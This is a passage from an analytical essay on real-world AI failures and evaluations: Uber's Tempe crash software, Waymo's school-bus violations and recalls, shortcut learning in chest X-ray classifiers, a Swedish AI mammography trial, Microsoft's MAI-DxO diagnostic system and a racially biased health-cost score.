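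Kenton and colleagues' test also shows a limit to the car's objective. The car would brake hard to avoid a collision, so its behaviour depended on whether braking would work. Once it calculated that a collision was unavoidable, the chance to hit someone at less than 39 mph had no influence on whether it braked hard. This limit came from Uber rather than from the street, because somebody there decided that a hard stop was worth making only if it would prevent the crash.

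Uber also chose the object classes, the braking limits and the number of operators. Not all of these choices are good evidence for a power explanation. Nobody gained from the software dropping an object's history, which looks like bad engineering. The missing goal for pedestrians is harder to excuse as an oversight. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, so the company knew about the danger and left the operator to handle it.

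The decision to use one operator fits the power explanation best. Uber said it allowed the company to test more cars, and the people who walked along Mill Avenue bore the added risk without any say in it. Arizona did not question the decision on their behalf either, since it required no application from companies that tested with someone in the car.

The city also played a small part. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, and signs telling people not to cross. The NTSB could not determine how Herzberg reached the median. After her death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

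### What Uber changed, and how newer cars predict

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put two people back in each car, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

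At the investigators' request, Uber ran the crash data through its newer software. Uber reported that the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied closely, so the result shows that the known fault could be fixed but not how the software would have handled an unfamiliar case. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it had tested this only at low speeds.

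Newer systems depend less on a list of goals. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. The model still identifies objects, but it also produces *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that it has learned to use to describe what the sensors detect. A later part of the model uses both the objects and the embeddings to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car. A separate layer of software then checks the proposed path. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same component producing the car's driving actions and its predictions about other road users.

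In principle, such a system can describe a person pushing a bicycle as something between a pedestrian and a cyclist, and it need not discard her earlier movement when her label changes. But its assumptions are harder to inspect. An engineer who read Uber's rules could have seen that they never assigned the goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Nobody can read a learned model that way, so engineers might discover a similar gap only in testing or on the road.

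People still step into the road between junctions. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had moved quickly into the road between two vehicles in a stopped queue, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car was travelling at about 17 mph before it braked and under 6 mph when it hit her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). An impact at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy of one at 17 mph. Uber's 2018 software would not have braked hard when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

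Waymo added that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That comparison starts from the speed the car was already travelling. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough before she appeared, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with other children nearby. A driver who sees a row of stopped cars outside a school may slow down in case a hidden child steps out.

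## Waymo and the stopped school buses, 2025–2026

In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. During the 2025–2026 school year, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

The first case to attract wide attention happened in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street to the right of a school bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and drove away along the other side. WXIA-TV, a local station, aired video of a Waymo car driving around a bus that month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17.

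Austin's school district reported far more cases, listing 19 since the start of the school year in a November letter to Waymo. In one, a car drove past the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), the district asked Waymo to stop running from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when school buses were picking up and dropping off students.

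By then Waymo had found a cause. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the company wrote that its engineers had noticed cars passing buses more often and in October had traced this to the August 20 release, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Suppose a car has stopped facing a school bus in a narrow street. If the bus is about to pull out, the car should clear the way, but if children are still boarding, it must not move. After the release, some cars wrongly calculated that they were blocking a bus, and clearing the way took priority over staying stopped. Waymo reversed that priority in an update, which it installed on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, before filing the recall on December 10.

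The fault probably doesn't explain every case. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, the earliest from September 25, but the Austin district alone had issued 20 by December 1, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six incidents in Atlanta since May, which suggests that at least one happened months before the August release.

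The violations continued after the update. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson put the Austin total at about two dozen by January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

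Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but that doesn't show how often they occurred, and NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In Austin's published counts, most violations came before the fix, so NHTSA presumably also counted later incidents or ones in other places. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported. That is encouraging, but a violation can lead to a citation only if it is detected. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while the Atlanta reports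 depend on people who happen to be watching.

A newer recall concerns a similar lapse. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on November 30 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes the incident in May that led to the second recall. A car correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when they had cleared, the car set off without being signalled to go and collided with another vehicle. Its software had recognised the order to stop but did not retain it while the officer was out of sight.

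### The morning of January 12

The NTSB's preliminary account gives the order of events in Austin on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., the bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. The empty Waymo car was coming from the other direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth human driver went by in the lane to the car's right. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by a fifth human driver.

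If the preliminary account is right, Waymo's November update could not have prevented this violation, because the fault was different from the one behind the earlier violations. The car waited for an answer and got a false one. It does not seem to have calculated that it was blocking the bus.

Up to that point the car had handled the situation better than most of the drivers around it. It had stopped, and the question it sent to the worker covered exactly what matters under the law. But the question combined two facts and allowed only one answer, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the answer did not show which. The worker saw only what the car sent, and the NTSB has not yet explained the answer. Abel and colleagues' argument about frames would allow the car and the worker to be treated as one system. That system had cameras pointed at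 the bus and a person able to recognise a school bus, but it failed in the exchange between the car and the worker.

How much weight the car should give a remote worker's answer depends on its estimate beforehand. Suppose the car put the probability that the bus was loading at 95%, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. A wrong "No" about a loading bus then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%, and a correct "No" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9%. After a "No", the car's estimate that children are boarding should still be 28%, which is plenty of reason to wait. If its initial estimate had been 50%, the remaining chance would be 2%. Someone at Waymo has to decide how high that chance must be to keep the car stopped.

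Outsiders don't know how often remote staff help driverless cars. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, and all of them refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. He also found that Waymo was the only one using workers overseas and that a substantial share of its remote workers had no US driving licence. The month before the Oltorf Street incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the car or the remote worker used to decide that the car could pass a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

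Always waiting when in doubt can also cause harm. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, describes remote staff overloaded with requests and nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. On Oltorf Street, though, waiting would have done very little harm, since the car was empty and the bus would soon have moved on.

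Blaming the worker, as prosecutors blamed the operator after Uber's crash in Tempe, would overlook Waymo's role. Waymo wrote the question, chose who would answer it and decided what the car would do with a "No". The worker had even less control than Uber's operator. They had no brake pedal and could see the street only through the car's cameras.

### Who decided that the cars would keep running

The January 12 incident happened during the hours when the district had asked Waymo to stay off the road. The district had written in its letter, quoted by GovTech, "We cannot allow Waymo to continue endangering our students." Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether the company had stopped running at those times or planned to. Waymo said it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal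 school bus passing* (2025). A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had "refused to cease operations" (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

The request covered a little over eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. Complying meant losing business during those hours, while the district's tickets were $300 each, or $6,000 for 20 citations. Ignoring NHTSA's December questions carried much larger penalties, up to $27,874 per violation per day. The same traffic law applies to a company and to a parent driving to work, but a fine that might make the parent more careful is negligible for a company with thousands of cars.

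The public bodies involved had very different powers:

| Body | What it could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Issue tickets and ask Waymo to stop | Both, without getting the pause it wanted |
| NHTSA | Investigate defects and press for a recall | Opened an investigation in 2025 and a recall query in 2026 |
| NTSB | Investigate and recommend | Opened an investigation in January 2026 |
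| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Restrict Waymo's permits | Barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 |

California acted after three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Nobody with similar power intervened over the school buses in Austin. Koopman could find no consequences for Waymo from Texas regulators, and argued that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. His comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet drives far more than any one person, but Waymo was left to decide for itself how to respond.

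Waymo can also limit where and when it drives while it works on a problem. For a 2026 recall over construction zones, NHTSA recorded that the company had restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy. For a separate recall over flooded roads, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather limits by April 20, 2026. Waymo could argue that the bus case was different because it believed it already had a fix when the district's request became public. That position was reasonable in late November but became harder to defend with each violation after the update.

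The August fault still looks like bad engineering, since Waymo decided on a fix within weeks of finding the cause. Unequal power seems to explain the refusal to pause better, because the people exposed to the risk would have chosen to pause but could not make Waymo do so. Waymo's safety board did consider the buses on December 2, including how often human drivers pass them illegally. That comparison is relevant, but it was made by the company's own board, on which no one from the district had a vote.

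### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo argues that its cars are safer than the drivers they replace. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that people in the city had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year until the district reduced the number. He said he was confident that Waymo performed better.

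The raw totals don't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers break the law at a higher rate, because people do far more of the driving. The 10,000 violations by human drivers, spread over about 36 school weeks, come to roughly 280 a week. Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 a week in Austin by November 20, 2025, or about one for every 185 by human drivers. If Waymo's cars accounted for less than 1 in 185 of the encounters with stopped school buses, they were breaking the law at a higher rate than people were. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse. A proper comparison requires the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped bus, which NHTSA asked for in December 2025.

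Waymo's evidence about crashes is much stronger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted more than 270 million driverless miles across Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reports that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, whoever was at fault. It also reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, a reduction of 95%, which implies three such crashes where about 58 were expected. With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%.

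Insurance claims are further evidence of a safety benefit. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which the reduction varied by crash type and was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

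These figures have limits. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so a car today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. The August release, for example, introduced a fault that no earlier mileage could have revealed. The figures also count only crashes, so they exclude cases where a car illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone.

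They do provide the best argument for refusing the district's request. A reduction of 841 crashes in 270 million miles is about 3.1 per million. At that rate, if the pause had moved 100,000 miles of driving a week from Waymo's cars to people, it would have caused about one extra injury crash every three weeks while preventing at most four or five violations. None of the violations had injured anyone, so a pause might have done more harm than good. But the calculation uses an average over five cities and all hours, and it assumes that Waymo's passengers would have travelled by car anyway. Parking an empty car, like the one on Oltorf Street, might not have sent anyone to a human driver. Waymo could also have routed its cars around streets where buses were stopping, or put safety drivers in them, as Koopman suggests. Either measure could have given the district much of the protection it wanted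 with less harm to everyone else.

The collision with the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica raises a similar problem with comparisons. If Waymo's model is right that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph instead of under 6, the Waymo car's impact had less than a fifth of the energy. But the model holds the approach speed fixed at the car's 17 mph. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

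If the car had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 when the girl appeared at the same distance, and had braked just as promptly and as hard, it would have stopped before reaching her. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225.

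The car was within the speed limit where it hit her, and nobody has found that it was driving illegally. But it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and NHTSA lists a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency's investigation also covers whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits near schools.

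## Chest X-ray classifiers and clinical trials

Bystanders can often see the result when a driverless car overlooks something, but a diagnostic classifier only returns a score. A high score for a sick patient's scan doesn't show whether the model responded to the disease or to some trace of where staff took the scan.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people want to use the model. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model can score well by finding tubes, which are easier to see than a slight collapse. In an emergency department, it might miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated yet and so don't have a tube. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues,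 2018) gives this example while reporting a similar problem with pneumonia.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' reports. The researchers trained neural networks on scans from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana scans for testing.

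They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Training scans | AUC on new scans from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
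| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Both, with pneumonia in 5% of patients at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Both, with pneumonia in 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The score of 0.931 partly reflects the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, so a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861.

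A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, with 400 pneumonia cases at hospital A and 10 at hospital B. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every scan from A the same high score and every scan from B the same low one. There are 410 × 1,590 = 651,900 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who does not:

- In 396,000 pairs, the sick patient is from A and the other from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
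- In 249,900 pairs, both are from the same hospital, so they tie.
- In 6,000 pairs, the sick patient is from B and the other from A, so the model ranks them wrongly.

The AUC is (396,000 + 124,950) / 651,900, or about 0.80, even though the model uses no information about the lungs. Within either hospital, it would perform no better than chance.

A real network combines which hospital an X-ray came from with how the lungs look. Suppose a certain shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. The shadow should raise the probability of pneumonia from 40% to 77% at hospital A, and from 1% to about 5% at hospital B. Both estimates are right, and a good doctor would also allow for how common the disease is. But at a third hospital, with patients like B's and the same scanners as A, the model may give a probability of 77% when the correct one is about 5%.

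Zech and colleagues' model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was about as good as its best result within a single site. The fall from 0.931 on the pooled test therefore shows mainly that the pooled test overstated how well the model could tell patients apart within one site. When set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of the other scans in the pooled test, but 77% in Indiana and 77% at NIH, which had supplied most of the data.

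The last two rows of the table are better evidence that shortcuts do harm. For those rows, Zech and colleagues picked 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, changing only how the cases were split between the hospitals. The uneven split made the network score much better on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on scans from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 scans there were positive.

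The researchers tested whether a network could learn to identify the hospital a scan came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, because hospitals use different tokens. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

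A model trained for a single hospital can still have this problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished portable X-rays from the two without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%).

Some of these traces reflect how people worked. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to move. The software that labelled that hospital's reports counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility. Power analysts are right that a model picks up an institution's habits from its training data, but it is harder to name anyone who gained from these habits.

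### COVID-19 models that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. The positive scans often came from one collection and the negative scans from another, so any difference between the collections also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to see what the models had learned.

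DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The first dataset was built in the usual way, with 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the same NIH hospital that Zech and colleagues had studied. The second came from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, which should have made its positive and negative scans more alike. The networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new scans from their own dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so one drop erased nearly half of the advantage over guessing and the other about 60%.

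Simpler networks had the same problem. So did networks tested with positive scans limited to those on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so normal-looking lungs in the Spanish patients cannot explain the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts in three ways:

1. They made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others picked out the left-right marker, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm.
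2. They trained another kind of network to redraw negative scans so that they looked positive, and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the markers and the image borders too.
3. They edited scans by hand. In one scan from a patient without COVID-19, they replaced the left-right marker with one from a positive scan. The network's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect.

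The third method is the most convincing because it changes one feature and measures the result. But the marker did not fully determine the network's estimate, which fell only from nearly 100% to about 99% when the researchers gave the positive scan the negative scan's marker.

Testing at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. The networks could also learn to tell a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and they could still do so on X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

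This probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent, because hospitals usually relied on laboratory tests. The failure looks like the result of rushed, poor engineering, and the remedy was fairly simple. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative scans.

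Defenders of the agency view do not usually count image classifiers as agents, so this case does little to weaken their view. But the view does depend on systems having representations, and an AUC of 0.99 could not establish what these networks represented. Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks raised the same problem, since nearly all the turns the networks produced were legal whether or not they had a sound map.

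### Whether newer models still do this

Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative scans in a public COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, warns that more data of the same kind may not help, and adds that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to certain network designs.

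Models also continue to do worse on data that differ from their training data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it was built from and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year later into the pandemic. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, published in October 2026, compared nine neural networks that detect heart murmurs from recordings. Their AUCs on recordings like those in training were all between about 0.82 and 0.90, and a network with 30 million parameters did no better on these than one with about a million. The networks' results on two outside datasets, however, were very different.

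A drop like this does not prove that a model used a shortcut, because the patients, the disease or the equipment may also have changed. Each network was also built for one task, so these results are weak evidence about general-purpose models such as GPT-5. Still, a hospital cannot rely on a score from the developer's own data.

### A trial in Swedish breast screening

A randomised trial measures whether patients do better when a clinic uses the model, regardless of which features the model responds to. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the first large trial of this kind in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI.

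Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software, Transpara, uses the same broad type of neural network that learned shortcuts from chest X-rays.

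| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference in detection, 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, which fell just short of statistical significance.

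The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them or before the next one is due. The rates amount to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, in groups of about 53,000 women each. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the finding by presenting the 12% reduction as established.

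Sensitivity rose mainly because screening with AI found more cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. The European panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Counting deaths would settle the question but would take many years.

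This is strong evidence that a classifier can help patients in a real clinic. The trial counted cancers, whereas the chest X-ray studies mostly compared a model's output with written reports. The gain in sensitivity also held across age groups and breast densities, so the average did not hide worse results for women with dense breasts.

The trial is a success for the instrument view. The software scored images, people had decided what each score would lead to, and radiologists judged the scans. The result does not require the software to have a goal. A power analyst would ask about the women with low scores, whose scans one radiologist read instead of two, and who had no say in where the cut-off lay. Women in the AI group did at least as well overall as those in the control group. Hospitals must still decide whether to use the saved hours to treat other patients or to reduce staff.

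A hospital elsewhere would need to reproduce much of the Swedish arrangement to expect the same benefit. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reviewed 22 long-running studies of such tools in use and found many ways for a working model to fail. One hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test, which altered the numbers that its patient-warning system received. Staff at clinics screening for diabetic eye disease took photographs in rooms that were too bright. In another case, software wrote medical histories that doctors rarely saw because the nurses had no time to print them.

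### A system that chooses the next test

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) starts with a short description of a patient and then, unlike a classifier, asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. Its language model plays several roles to propose diagnoses and debate which tests are worthwhile. *Science* published the results in October 2026.

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3%, compared with 46.8% for the physicians. The tests it ordered would have cost a third to a half as much as theirs, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

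The physicians' score depends heavily on the rules. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that doctors got only 19.9% right in a 2025 version of the journal test, where they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Doctors in the 2026 version also worked alone, although specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the system's lead there was smaller but still large.

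Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians checked 71 of the emergency records and corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the unchecked records are similar, almost a fifth of the diagnoses used to score both the physicians and the system could be wrong.

The ability to choose tests matters because a test's value depends on how its result would change the probabilities of the possible diagnoses. Suppose a system gives illness A a probability of 60% and illness B 40%. A test that comes back positive in 90% of patients with either illness doesn't help, since either result leaves those probabilities unchanged. A test that is positive in 90% of patients with A and 10% of those with B is far more useful, because a positive result raises the probability of A to 93% and a negative one lowers it to 14%. To order tests well, a system has to work out how each possible result would change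 its probabilities and whether that is worth the price.

This is the instrumental value that Butlin looks for in an agent and finds missing in image classifiers. MAI-DxO operates in a closed loop because each question it asks determines the answer it gets, which affects its next question. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an intermediate case. An OpenAI model diagnosed past emergency patients at three points between arrival and admission, and it often outperformed doctors. The researchers fixed those points in advance, so the model did not choose all the evidence it interpreted.

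Butlin does not count planning that programmers supply, so whether MAI-DxO meets his full definition depends on how its language model learned to value a question. Most of the skill seems to lie in the language model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases with only a short prompt, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Microsoft's roles added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400. They helped weaker models much more, but made no significant difference on the emergency cases.

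The patients were simulated. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that another AI system looked up the answers in existing records. MAI-DxO could still have been choosing, just as a pilot in a flight simulator has to plan even though no aircraft moves. We could apply Kenton and colleagues' test to MAI-DxO by making one blood test unreliable, telling the system so, and seeing whether it orders something else.

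The simulation matters much more for the claim that the system is a better doctor. A real biopsy can injure a patient, and a real scan can take days while the illness gets worse. Real patients forget or withhold information. When a record lacked a test result, the simulator could make one up, and if these results tended to support the diagnosis in the file, the task was easier than it would be in a hospital.

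Some evidence also supports the instrument view. Microsoft defined good performance as a correct diagnosis at a low price, using prices from a standard US list. By that measure, a painful test is better than a painless one that is slightly more expensive. MAI-DxO chose its tests, but neither it nor any patient set the criteria for comparing them.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will receive their usual care, and researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions. So for now, MAI-DxO will have less influence on patients' care than the Swedish software, which determines how many radiologists look at a woman's scan even though it cannot ask questions.

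## Health-cost scores and knee pain

Researchers can test the effect of a target by training the same kind of model on the same patients with a different target and comparing which patients each model ranks highest. Two studies of American patients come close to doing this, and they are the nearest thing to an experiment on the claim that imposed targets carry existing inequalities into a system's outputs.

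Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial score that health systems and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. They did not name the product, but ICD10monitor's *A Tyranny of Algorithms* identifies it as Optum's Impact Pro. The chosen patients get dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments, which are too expensive to offer everyone. By industry estimates, organisations apply scores of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

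These researchers had the score's inputs, target and outputs, which outsiders can rarely see in a commercial product, along with records of the patients' later health. Their main sample was 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

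### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

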